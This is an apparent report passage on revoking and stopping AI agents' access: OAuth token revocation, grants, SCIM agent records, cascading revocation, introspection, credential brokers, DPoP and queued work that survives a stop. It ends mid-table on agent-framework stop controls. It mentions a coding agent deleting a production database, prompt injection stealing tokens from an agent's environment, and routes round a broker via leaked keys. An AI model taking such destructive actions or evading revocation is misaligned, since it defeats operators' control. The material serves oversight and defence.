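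1. The agent's software sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address over an encrypted connection. It can add a hint about whether this is an access token or a refresh token.
2. The software includes its client identifier and, if it can keep a secret, proves its identity.
3. The server checks that it issued the token to this program, and refuses the request if it didn't.
4. The server invalidates the token immediately, although some of its machines may learn of the change later than others.
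5. Depending on its policy, the server also revokes related tokens and the grant behind them.
6. The server replies with a success code.

If the program asks the server to revoke a refresh token, the server should also invalidate every access token based on the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens. If the program asks it to revoke an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token but doesn't have to. Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, an agent that loses its refresh token can keep using its current access token until it expires.

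Services differ in what revoking a token removes. On Connect2id's authorization server, revoking an access or refresh token ends all the tokens that the program holds for that user and deletes any stored grant, according to the company's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*. *Revoke Token*, from the developer email service Resend, says that revoking the refresh token ends the whole grant, including its access tokens, but that a program can't revoke an access token by itself. At the printing company ezeep, access tokens can't be revoked at all. ezeep's *Token Revocation* tells programs to stop using an access token after revoking its refresh token, but the access token may work for up to another hour, and an agent that someone is trying to stop may keep using it.

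The engineer probably can't use this procedure anyway, because the request has to come from the program that received the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for cleanup and say it generally isn't meant as a defence against theft or abuse. They expect users to use other methods to remove grants, and servers to use other methods to cancel tokens for security reasons. The engineer needs an administrator's page at the authorization server, or Amira's list of connected apps.

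An engineer who controls the agent's software can't rely on the success code to confirm that a token was revoked. The server also returns that code for an invalid token, because such a token already doesn't work. A script that sent a truncated copy of the token could therefore report success while the real token stayed valid.

### What stops and what keeps working

Suppose Amira also has an agent that sorts her mail, and her colleagues use the same invoice agent for their own work. Each row below assumes that the invoice agent relies on whatever the action removes.

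| Action | Does the invoice agent stop? | Does Amira keep working? | Do her other agents keep working? | Do other users of the invoice agent keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one access token | Only until it gets another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke the refresh token | Yes, once its access tokens end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove Amira's app grant | Yes, for Amira, once its access tokens end | Yes | Yes, unless they belong to the same application | Yes |
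| Disable the application's registration | Yes, for everyone, once its access tokens end | Yes | Yes, unless they belong to the same application | No |
| Disable the agent's own account | Yes, once its access tokens end | Yes | Yes, unless they share the account | No, if their agent uses the same account |
| End Amira's login sessions | Until she signs in again | Yes, after signing in again | Not if they use her sessions | Yes |
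| Change the password she gave the agent | Usually | Only with the new password | Not if they use the old password | Yes |
| Disable Amira's account | Yes | No | Not if they use her access | Yes |

The engineer can cut off the agent without cutting off its user by revoking the refresh token, removing the grant, or disabling the agent's own account. Disabling the account may interrupt Amira's colleagues.

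If Amira pasted her password into the agent, the engineer has no grant, registration or agent account to remove. The engineer has to change the password, which disrupts Amira. If the agent has stayed signed in, the engineer has to end Amira's sessions too. A browser agent is no easier to separate, because it regains access as soon as Amira signs in again in the same browser.

A personal token is a partial exception among human credentials, because if Amira created one just for the invoice agent, she can delete it and keep her password and other tokens.

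The engineer also has to know which identity the agent was using at the time. If it uses delegated tokens during the day and its own account at night, removing Amira's grant won't stop it from drafting payments at 2 a.m., even though the engineer would see that the grant was revoked.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 several companies had to revoke Drift's access for many customers at once. Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the agent to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and customer records.

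According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. From there, the attacker reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the breach, that the attacker used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

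Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers only to possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number of customers".

On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers had to authorise the connection again to keep using it. Salesloft asked them to do so in an alert that day but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens, as the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. A customer could have reconnected without realising that it needed to check whether its data had been stolen.

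The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on August 28, revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Larsen and colleagues say that the attacker could have reached only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company. A stolen administrator's password might have exposed many more accounts.

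At 04:09 UTC the same day, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection for every customer. About fifteen hours later, it announced that it had also disabled all of Salesloft's other integrations, though Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity in them. Salesforce restored those integrations on September 7 but kept Drift disconnected.

Both companies' main products kept running. Salesloft's customers could still call people, book meetings and send emails from its platform, but its sales forecasts were unavailable and records stopped passing between the two systems. Cutting off an agent's access doesn't remove the data it has already collected. Salesloft told customers that its own AI agents would keep working, using data they had copied from Salesforce before the disconnection.

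The revocations also left other credentials in place. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its client keys, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys (long-lived keys for programs) that they managed themselves. Those customers had to revoke the keys at each service. Customers also had to search the stolen records for passwords and keys, which an attacker could still use after Drift's tokens were cancelled.

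I think the breach is good evidence for giving each application its own tokens, because Salesforce could shut out Drift everywhere without closing customers' accounts. It also shows how broad the response can be, since businesses lost Salesloft connections that nobody had found to be compromised. Salesforce used the same kind of control again in June 2026, when it disabled the Klue Battlecards app for all customers after detecting unusual activity, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

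### Off switches in Claude Cowork

Revoking a credential may remove more than the engineer wants. In Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), Cameron Pavey uses the deletion of PocketOS's production database to make this point. Nobody could have suspended the coding agent's ability to write to the database for ten minutes while they investigated, because its credential could only be revoked as a whole. (The deletion took nine seconds, so the option wouldn't have saved the database.)

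Claude Cowork's connector controls allow smaller interruptions. Clinton recommends planning three levels of response before an incident: disabling write operations on one connector, withdrawing access from particular groups, and switching off connectors for the whole organisation. At the first level, the invoice agent could still read invoices but not draft payments. Anthropic says an organisation's owner can also turn off Cowork for all users.

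The smaller interruptions can still affect Amira's colleagues. If an administrator disables payment drafting for the whole organisation, everyone's invoice agents lose it. The administrator can also restrict a role, which leaves other users unaffected if the company has put the affected users in a role of their own.

These switches control what people can do through Anthropic's product. Clinton doesn't say that the switches cancel the tokens at the mail service or payment system, so a company that suspects theft should revoke them there too, as Salesforce and Google did with Drift's tokens.

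### When Amira leaves the company

In the cases so far, the company has wanted to stop the agent and let Amira keep working. When she leaves, it has to cut off her access but may want to keep the agent running. The result again depends on how someone connected the agent.

| How the agent gets its access | What happens when Amira's account closes | Who is responsible for the agent afterwards | How someone takes over |
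|---|---|---|---|
| Her password or login session | It stops | Nobody | A colleague connects it to their own account |
| A personal token she created | It stops if the service cancels her tokens, but otherwise carries on | Nobody | An administrator deletes the token and sets up new access |
| Her app grant | It stops once the authorization server ends the grant | Nobody | A colleague authorises the application |
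| Delegated tokens that name her | Work for her stops, but work for colleagues continues | Whoever owns the agent's identity | A colleague starts new work under their own name |
| Its own account, with her as sole owner | It carries on | Nobody | An administrator names a new owner |
| Its own account, owned by the finance team | It carries on | The finance team | The team only has to remove her |

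If an agent stops when Amira is cut off, somebody notices the invoices piling up. An agent left running without an owner is harder to spot, because its account may keep working for months while nobody reads its logs or checks whether it still needs its permissions.

A personal token can have the same result. If Amira's employer disables her account at its identity provider but her account at an outside service stays open, a token she created there may still work. The company therefore needs a way to tell each service that she has left.

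### Removing accounts with SCIM

Many companies do this with SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management. When Amira joins, her employer's system sends her name, job title and email address to each connected service, which creates a record for her. If she changes jobs within the company, the system updates her groups and roles. When she leaves, it tells the services to deactivate or delete her record, a step called deprovisioning.

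Deprovisioning Amira doesn't necessarily affect her agent, which may have its own account in the payment system. SCIM's standard records were designed for people and groups, so *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for agents. The record has a name, a unique identifier, a list of owners and an `active` field, which an administrator can set to false to disable the agent across services.

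The draft by Wahl and colleagues lets each service decide what `active` means, so setting it to false doesn't guarantee that the agent's existing tokens stop working. Listing the agent's owners is optional. Owners can be people, groups or other agents, and the draft has no rule for what happens when one leaves.

A company could make its own rule to search for agents that list Amira as their only owner and keep her account open until someone has reassigned them. That might delay closing a dismissed employee's account, so it would be safer to suspend any agent without an owner. Making the finance team the owner from the start avoids most of these problems, as long as someone on the team checks the agent.

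Kushwaha (2026) gives more detail about tokens in *SCIM Agent Governance Extension*, a proposed addition to Wahl and colleagues' draft. An administrator could suspend an agent temporarily, in which case services should revoke or suspend its tokens. If an agent is quarantined for a security investigation, services must revoke its tokens, block all its access and preserve its record as evidence. Archiving is permanent and also requires services to revoke the agent's tokens. If the company later wants an agent to do the same job, it should create a new identity.

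The engineer would probably choose quarantine for the repeated payments. Kushwaha's optional end date may be more useful for an agent that Amira left behind. His example is a finance team's invoice-review agent, whose identity is valid until December 31, 2026. After that date, services should treat the agent as suspended and issue it no new tokens, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

Neither draft is a standard. Wahl and colleagues, who include employees of Microsoft and Okta, submitted theirs as individuals, and it is due to expire on December 7, 2026. The draft by Kushwaha, who works at Oracle, is due to expire on January 27, 2027. An earlier proposal, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), expired in April.

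### Revoking access along a chain of agents

An agent may have passed some of its authority to others before the engineer revokes its access. If the invoice agent has asked the supplier checker to read old invoices, the company will usually want to stop that too. Cascading revocation withdraws a permission and every permission derived from it.

The authorization server has to know which permissions those are. Lodderstedt and colleagues' rule covers access tokens based on the same grant, but they wrote it before the token exchange standard existed and don't discuss tokens that an agent gets by exchanging another token. A company should therefore test whether revoking the invoice agent's token also ends the supplier checker's, rather than assume it does.

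A system can work out what a revocation should remove only if it has kept a record of who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives an example in which a list of current permissions isn't enough. An administrator lets a manager post in a channel and pass that permission on, and the manager gives it to an agent. The agent then receives the same permission again, either from the administrator or from the manager. It can post in both cases. But if the administrator revokes the manager's permission, the agent should keep its access only if the second grant came from the administrator, because otherwise both of its permissions came through the manager.

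*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that cancelling everything further down the chain is wrong whenever an agent has another, independent source of authority, and that it can also miss work an agent has already handed to something outside the chain.

### When two departments share an agent

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for withdrawing one delegation from a shared agent without affecting the others. Suppose Amira's company has authorised an invoice agent and a purchasing agent. Each has separately authorised the supplier checker, which has authorised a fourth agent to look up bank details.

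```text
company --> invoice agent -----+
   |                           |
   |                           v
   |                    supplier checker --> bank lookup
   |                           ^
   |                           |
   +------> purchasing agent --+
```

Each arrow is a delegation. An agent has authority if it can be reached from the company by following at least one unbroken path of valid arrows. For a graph *G*, let reach(*G*) be everything that can be reached in this way. If someone revokes an arrow *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are:

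*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without". The company finds every agent that has authority before the change and every agent that would still have it afterwards, then stops only those in the first group but not the second.

If the finance department revokes the invoice agent's delegation to the supplier checker, no agent loses authority, because the checker and the bank lookup still have a path through the purchasing agent. A simple cascade would have stopped both and interrupted the purchasing department's work.

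A cascade can also stop too few agents. Suppose the purchasing agent had never authorised the checker, and another company ran the bank lookup. The bank lookup should then lose its authority along with the checker. If the cascade covers only agents in the first company's records, it stops the checker but misses the bank lookup.

The effect of revoking several arrows at once must be calculated jointly. If the engineer revokes both arrows into the supplier checker, the checker and the bank lookup should stop. But if each revocation is calculated separately, it stops no agents, because the other arrow is still in place. Software that added the two results would leave both agents running. In tests on randomly generated graphs, Liu and colleagues found that adding separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

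They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation, under different rules.

| Rule | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Shared agents correctly kept running |
|---|---|---|
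| VERA | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Stop everything further down the chain | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |

A cascade limited to one organisation gave the right result in 49% of the withdrawals. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

The researchers defined the right result with VERA's own rule, which makes its perfect score less impressive. It is more informative that the simpler rules failed so often, and that VERA's software could check the answers from signed records without contacting a central server. Checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took just under half a second. The workflows were controlled tests, so they don't establish how often real companies' agents share authority in this way.

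The rule also fits only some arrangements. If finance and purchasing must both approve the supplier checker, losing either approval should stop it. The rule must be applied to each permission separately. If the purchasing agent let the checker read only purchase orders, that grant shouldn't preserve the checker's access to invoices.

Even when the calculation is right, the supplier checker may use the authority it kept through purchasing to finish a harmful request from the invoice agent. VERA also relies on other software to deliver the revocation to the services that enforce it.

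## How quickly a revoked agent loses access

Suppose the engineer revokes the invoice agent's refresh token at 2:10 a.m., and the authorization server confirms it immediately. If the agent received an hour-long access token at 2:05, it may be able to keep drafting payments until 3:05.

The delay comes from how the payment system checks tokens. If the access token is a signed JWT, the payment system can check it without contacting the authorization server. It verifies the signature with the server's public key, which it already has, and confirms that the token comes from the right issuer, names the payment system as its audience, covers the requested action and hasn't expired. Revocation changes a record at the authorization server but not the token itself, so the token still passes every check until it expires.

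Local checks are fast, and they keep the payment system running when the authorization server is down. But a company that relies on them alone can't withdraw a token before it expires.

### Shorter token lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to issue access tokens that expire sooner. If they last five minutes, the agent loses access within five minutes of the engineer revoking its refresh token, because it can't get a new access token.

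If an agent makes *r* calls a minute and its token lasts *L* minutes, it can make at most *rL* calls after revocation. If revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, half of it remains on average, so the expected number is *rL*/2. An agent making 20 calls a minute with a 60-minute token can make up to 1,200 more calls, or 600 on average. With a five-minute token, it can make up to 100, or 50 on average.

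These figures assume that the agent calls at a steady rate, holds one access token and can't get another. If the engineer forgets to revoke the refresh token, neither limit applies. The figures also assume that the agent uses each token until it expires, but many programs renew early to avoid interruptions. If the agent replaces its 60-minute token after 48 minutes, it has between 12 and 60 minutes left when it is revoked, and the average rises to 720 calls. Some services also accept tokens for a few minutes after expiry in case two machines' clocks disagree. Five minutes of tolerance would double the maximum for a five-minute token.

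The count starts when the engineer revokes access, which may be long after the trouble began. It also gives every call the same weight, however harmful. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, enough time for three calls at this rate. Short lifetimes are much better at stopping a long run of duplicate payments than a single disastrous command.

Short-lived tokens increase traffic to the authorization server. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens make 12,000 renewals an hour, compared with 1,000 if their tokens last an hour. With five-minute tokens, a server outage of more than five minutes also stops all the agents. A company can reduce both problems by giving the invoice agent five-minute tokens for drafting payments and hour-long tokens for reading invoices.

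Many agents don't use expiring tokens. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which often work until someone replaces them. The paper also lists token lifetimes among the gaps in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents.

### Asking the authorization server about each token

The payment system could instead send a query to check whether a token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this.

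1. The agent sends its access token to the payment system with a request.
2. The payment system sends the token to the authorization server's introspection address and proves its own identity, so that strangers can't use the address to test guessed tokens.
3. The authorization server looks up the token and replies. If the token is valid, the reply may also include its scope, user, client identifier and expiry time.
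4. The payment system carries out the request or refuses it.

For a revoked token, the reply can be as short as this:

```json
{ "active": false }
```

The authorization server gives the same answer for expired and unknown tokens. If the payment system introspects the token on every call, it refuses the agent's first call after revocation.

Checking each token with the authorization server adds a network request to every call. A thousand agents making 20 calls a minute would generate 20,000 queries a minute, and each call would wait for an answer. The queries would also show whoever runs the authorization server when and where each token was used, which matters if another company runs it.

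If the authorization server stops responding, the payment system must either refuse every request or accept tokens it hasn't checked. Refusing stops the company's agents and any people whose tokens it checks the same way. Accepting unchecked tokens lets an attacker who can disrupt the authorization server keep a revoked token working. For payments, refusing is usually safer.

The standard lets services cache answers, or store and reuse them for a while. If the payment system keeps each answer for 30 seconds, it sends two queries a minute for the invoice agent instead of 20, and the agent can make at most 10 calls after the revocation. The payment system could also reuse answers when the agent reads invoices but send a new query before every payment draft.

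Introspection also helps only if the service queries a server that has a record of the revocation. Under the identity assertion draft, for example, the outside document service's authorization server issues the agent's access token. If Amira's employer disables the agent at its identity provider, the authorization server may still report the token as active unless someone notifies it of the change.

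### Sending out revocation events

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to pass on such news from one system, called the transmitter, to another, called the receiver. An accompanying standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. If the document service had adopted both, the engineer's revocation could reach it this way.

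1. The document service sets up a stream of events with the employer's identity provider, long before any incident.
2. The engineer ends the agent's session at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider creates a signed message stating what happened, to whom and when.
4. It sends the message to the document service, or the service collects it at its next check.
5. The document service verifies the signature, acknowledges the message and finds the sessions or tokens it concerns.
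6. The service refuses the agent's next request.

This avoids a query for every call, because the identity provider sends a message only when something changes. But both organisations have to build and maintain the connection, and the service has to match each message to the right tokens. If the message identifies only Amira, the service may end her own session or stop all her agents. The framework lets a message identify something more specific, such as a session or an application, but the two organisations need to agree on names for them.

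The framework also lets the receiver decide how to respond, so a service could acknowledge the event and keep accepting the token until it expires. But the Coalition for Secure AI says services should subscribe to revocation events and stop accepting the affected tokens immediately. It allows grace periods for operations already under way, but prefers fast revocation for high-risk delegations.

Microsoft uses the same idea in Entra's continuous access evaluation. According to its documentation, ordinary Entra access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, so an agent making 20 calls a minute could make up to 1,800 after its refresh token was revoked. With continuous access evaluation, Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response to critical events but warns that notice of an event can take up to 15 minutes to spread, in which time the agent could make 300 calls.

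Because services can now reject tokens early, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. The longer lifetime reduces renewals and makes the system less sensitive to outages, but it makes a lost revocation event more serious. If a service never received the event and had no other check, the agent could make up to 33,600 more calls.

The events that trigger Microsoft's faster response include disabling a user's account, changing the user's password and revoking all of the user's refresh tokens. Any of these would disrupt Amira as well as her agent. Microsoft has a separate version for service principals that call its Graph interface, and disabling the service principal is one of its triggers. An agent with its own account may therefore be easier to stop quickly without cutting off its user, if the company confirms that this version covers the type of account its agents use.

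### Refusing the next request at a broker

A credential broker is a proxy or gateway that adds the real credential to an agent's requests, so the agent never holds it. Because every request has to go through the broker, an engineer can tell the broker to refuse the agent's next one. The service's token may still be valid, but the agent has no copy to use.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved credentials out of reach of the code Claude writes in its hosted agent service. At first, that code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited access, and that assumption may fail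 with each new model.

Claude now reaches outside tools through a proxy.

1. Anthropic keeps the OAuth tokens for outside services in a vault, a protected store that the sandbox can't reach.
2. When Claude calls a tool, the proxy receives the request with a token associated with that session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find the corresponding credential in the vault.
4. The proxy calls the outside service with that credential.

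The software that runs Claude and passes on its tool calls never receives the credentials either. Someone who stole the session token might be able to use the proxy, but couldn't get the real credential to use elsewhere.

In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, a reverse proxy similarly adds the connector tokens. Clinton's principle is that the agent's environment should never hold "a credential worth stealing". This arrangement also helps explain how Cowork's single switch can disable connectors in sessions already in progress. Clinton doesn't say how long the switch takes to work, so a company that depends on it should time it in a drill.

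Anthropic handles Git, the system that programmers use to track code changes, differently. When it sets up the sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to copy the code, then builds the token into the local connection to the repository. Claude can then send and fetch changes without handling the token. These exchanges don't go through the vault or proxy, so an engineer would presumably have to revoke the repository token or shut down the sandbox to end Claude's access.

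The table compares the remedies for an agent making 20 calls a minute. The zeros leave out requests that a service has already accepted.

| Remedy | Most calls after revocation | Extra work for one agent | What happens in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 1,200 | 1 renewal an hour | The agent stops if it can't renew before its token expires |
| 5-minute token | 100 | 12 renewals an hour | The same, but within five minutes |
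| Introspection on every call | 0 | 20 queries a minute | The service refuses everyone or accepts unchecked tokens |
| Introspection cached for 30 seconds | 10 | 2 queries a minute | The same, once the cached answer is too old |
| Microsoft's pushed events | 300 | A message when something changes | The token may work until it expires, up to 28 hours |
| Broker that checks every request | 0 | An extra step in every call | Every agent that uses the broker stops |

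### Getting traffic through the broker

A broker can add a credential only to requests that it can read. Most internet traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so an ordinary proxy between them can't read the requests. Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code offers two solutions.

A company can keep a credential out of the agent's environment in two ways. The first is to give the agent a custom tool. When the agent uses the tool to fetch an invoice, for example, software outside the agent's environment makes the authenticated request. This method requires a tool for each service. The second is to use a proxy that decrypts each request, adds the credential and encrypts the request again. The proxy works with any web service, but the company has to install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that the agent's programs will trust it.

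Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. A request that bypasses the broker has no credential attached, so a service that requires one should refuse it. Companies can also block all traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, so that an agent that has credentials from elsewhere can't use them at services the proxy doesn't allow. The hosting company Vercel puts the broker at the network boundary, where its sandbox firewall adds the credentials, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

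### MiniScope and SUDP

Two research systems combine a broker with a check on what the agent may do. Zhou and Zhang group them because both leave the credentials with an intermediary.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, place the broker between an agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent starts with no permissions and holds only a session token. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make. MiniScope then works out which scopes the plan needs. The choice isn't always obvious: in Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 available operations. For a set of scopes *S*, MiniScope solves:

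minimise Σ cost(*s*) over all *s* in *S*, so that *S* permits every call in the plan

The program penalizes each scope according to the number of operations it allows, which favors narrow scopes. If the agent doesn't yet have the selected scopes, the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope then intercepts every call, checks it against the session's permissions and, if the call is permitted, replaces the session token with the user's real credential.

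In MiniScope, users can withdraw a permission by editing its stored entry, much as they would on a phone. But MiniScope copies a user's permanent permissions into each new session, so the change must also reach the session's copy to affect an agent that is already running. Otherwise, the agent may keep the permission until the session ends.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications and found that it added 1–6% to the time an agent took, not counting the time users spent on approvals. MiniScope checks which operations an agent uses but not their details, so if Amira lets her agent send mail, MiniScope won't stop it from writing to the wrong supplier.

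*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the user approve a specific operation. Its broker, called the custodian, keeps the user's credentials encrypted. If Amira's agent were to draft a payment, the exchange would go like this.

1. The agent proposes the operation *o*, including the supplier and the amount.
2. The custodian adds a random value *r*, which it will accept only once, and sends both to Amira's device.
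3. The device shows Amira the payment. If she agrees, her passkey (a cryptographic key that stays on her device) signs *β* = *H*(label ‖ *r* ‖ *H*(*o*)).
4. The same use of the passkey produces a key that unlocks the stored credentials, and her device sends it to the custodian with the signature.
5. The custodian checks the signature and the expiry time, unlocks the credential, drafts the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

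Here *H* is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label marks what the signature is for. If the agent changed the supplier after Amira approved the payment, the fingerprint would change and the signature would no longer match.

A single-use approval leaves almost nothing to revoke, because it stops working after one payment. But Amira would have to be awake to give it. For the nightly runs, she could instead sign a standing approval with an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum number of uses. An approval for 40 drafts before six in the morning would limit the agent to 40 even if nobody noticed a problem. With no maximum, an eight-hour approval would allow 9,600 calls at 20 a minute, so the company would also need a way to cancel it at the custodian.

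In tests on one machine, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call that otherwise took 0.45. The tests used software in place of the passkey and did not include the time a person takes to decide. That time is likely to be the main delay, and Yu and colleagues list measuring it as future work.

### What a broker can and can't separate

A broker works with any of the three identities. It can hold a token for Amira's account, the credentials for the agent's own account, or a delegated token that names both Amira and the agent. In each case the engineer can stop the agent at the broker without affecting Amira's login.

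Even if the agent's access depended on Amira's password, the broker could hold the password and sign in for the agent. The agent would never have it, so the engineer could stop the agent without changing the password. That would solve the worst problem with shared passwords, although the payment system would still attribute the agent's actions to Amira.

If every credential sits behind one broker, all the agents that depend on it stop when it fails. The broker is also an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over may gain access to every connected service. SUDP's encryption protects the stored credentials if someone copies the custodian's disk, but the custodian has to decrypt them in memory to use them. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian on hardware that protects its memory from the rest of the machine.

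The Coalition for Secure AI says that when a gateway for highly capable agents fails, it must refuse requests, and there must be a planned fallback, such as halting the agent or returning to human approval. Amira's company could let staff draft urgent payments themselves until the broker recovers. Running several copies of the broker would make an outage less likely, but a revocation has to reach every copy. If the copies reused old permission checks for 30 seconds, the agent could again make up to 10 calls after its access was revoked.

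A broker also can't stop an agent that has another credential and a route around the broker. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose credentials stored there. Yu and colleagues cite an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents. If the invoice agent found an old payment-system key this way, it could bypass the broker just as it could bypass a gateway. The engineer would then have to find that key and revoke it at the payment system.

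### Making stolen copies useless

Someone may also have copied the agent's token. The copy works until the original expires, and the thief may make far more than 20 calls a minute. A sender-constrained token prevents this by working only for a program that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key.

One way to issue such tokens is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension published in 2023.

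1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short message with the private key and includes the public key.
3. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, usually by putting the key's fingerprint in the token.
4. For every call, the agent's software signs a new message containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
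5. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one tied to the token.

A thief who copied the token from a log couldn't sign the message, so a service that enforces DPoP would refuse the call. Copying an old signed message as well wouldn't help much, because each message covers only one address and type of request, and the service can reject messages that are old or that it has already seen. DPoP requires a signature for each call and support from the agent's software, the authorization server and the service. NIST says DPoP can reduce the risk in many cases of token theft.

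DPoP doesn't make revocation faster. The invoice agent has the private key, so it can keep using its own token until the token expires or the service learns of the revocation. Yu and colleagues make the related objection that the agent still holds access it can use repeatedly, and that an attacker who controls it through hidden instructions can have it make the calls. A thief who copies both the private key and the token can make the calls directly. Keeping the key in hardware that won't release it prevents the copying, but an attacker who controls the agent's machine may still be able to use the hardware to sign requests.

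## Work that continues after a token is revoked

Suppose the engineer has revoked every token the invoice agent held, and the payment system is refusing its calls. At 2:20 a.m. another duplicate draft still appears. The agent had put a job in the payment system's queue at 2:05, while its token was valid. The payment system checked the token then and accepted the job. A worker, which is a program that carries out queued jobs, later ran it under the worker's own account. The worker doesn't use the agent's token, so revoking that token doesn't stop the job.

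An agent can leave behind several other things that have the same result.

| What the agent leaves behind | How it could still have an effect | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | A worker creates a payment draft later | Removing the job, or having the payment system refuse it |
| Timer | A scheduled program emails suppliers at 4 a.m. | Deleting the schedule |
| Webhook (a web address that a service calls when something happens) | A new invoice starts a program that drafts a payment | Removing the webhook |
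| Reservation | The payment system holds part of the budget and completes the draft later | Cancelling the reservation or letting it expire |
| Sub-agent | The supplier checker carries on with its part of the job | Stopping its work on that job |
| Credential issued from the first one | Another agent uses a token that it got by exchange | Revoking that token too |

A timer or webhook is dangerous if it starts a program that has its own credentials. One that only restarts the invoice agent does little harm, because the restarted agent can't get a token.

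### Three confirmations and a late effect

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, describes an agent that has made a reservation with an outside service and put a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has ended. All three confirmations are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect, such as a payment.

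Each confirmation covers less than it seems to. Revoking the token stops a request only if the service checks the token, and the process ending shows only that one program has stopped on one machine. The meaning of the acknowledgement depends on the protocol.

The July 2026 version of MCP has an extension for long jobs, such as converting a video or migrating a database, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The server replies with a task identifier, which the agent's software uses to check on the job or ask the server to cancel it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification states that the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes first.

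The specification also lets the agent's software delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it asks for cancellation. That is convenient for developers, but in an incident the engineer needs the task identifier to find out how the task ended.

Cancellation is similarly limited in A2A, the protocol for communication between agents. The server tries to cancel the task but may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation, according to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for an A2A client library. Google Cloud's *Method* reference for A2A cancellation says to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. An engineer could easily mistake the lack of updates for proof that the work has stopped.

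Software built on these protocols can make the status even less reliable. An A2A toolkit from coding-crashkurse gives a worker 60 seconds by default to respond to a cancellation, then marks the task as cancelled whether or not the worker has responded, so the task list may show "cancelled" for work that is still running.

Neither protocol could reasonably guarantee more, since no server can recall a payment that a bank has already made. But an acknowledgement is weak evidence that work has stopped. In the Internet-Draft *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, Abak (2026) makes the same point about stop instructions in general, that a record of sending one doesn't show that every service received or applied it. A missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that work continued, because the service may have stopped it and the reply been lost.

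### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and provides controls to pause a run, cancel it or limit its duration. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls in six widely used frameworks prevent further actions. The main tests used small programs with no language model. Each tool wrote to a log when its action took effect, so Khan could see whether that happened before or after the stop.

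| Framework | Another action took effect during an approval pause | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
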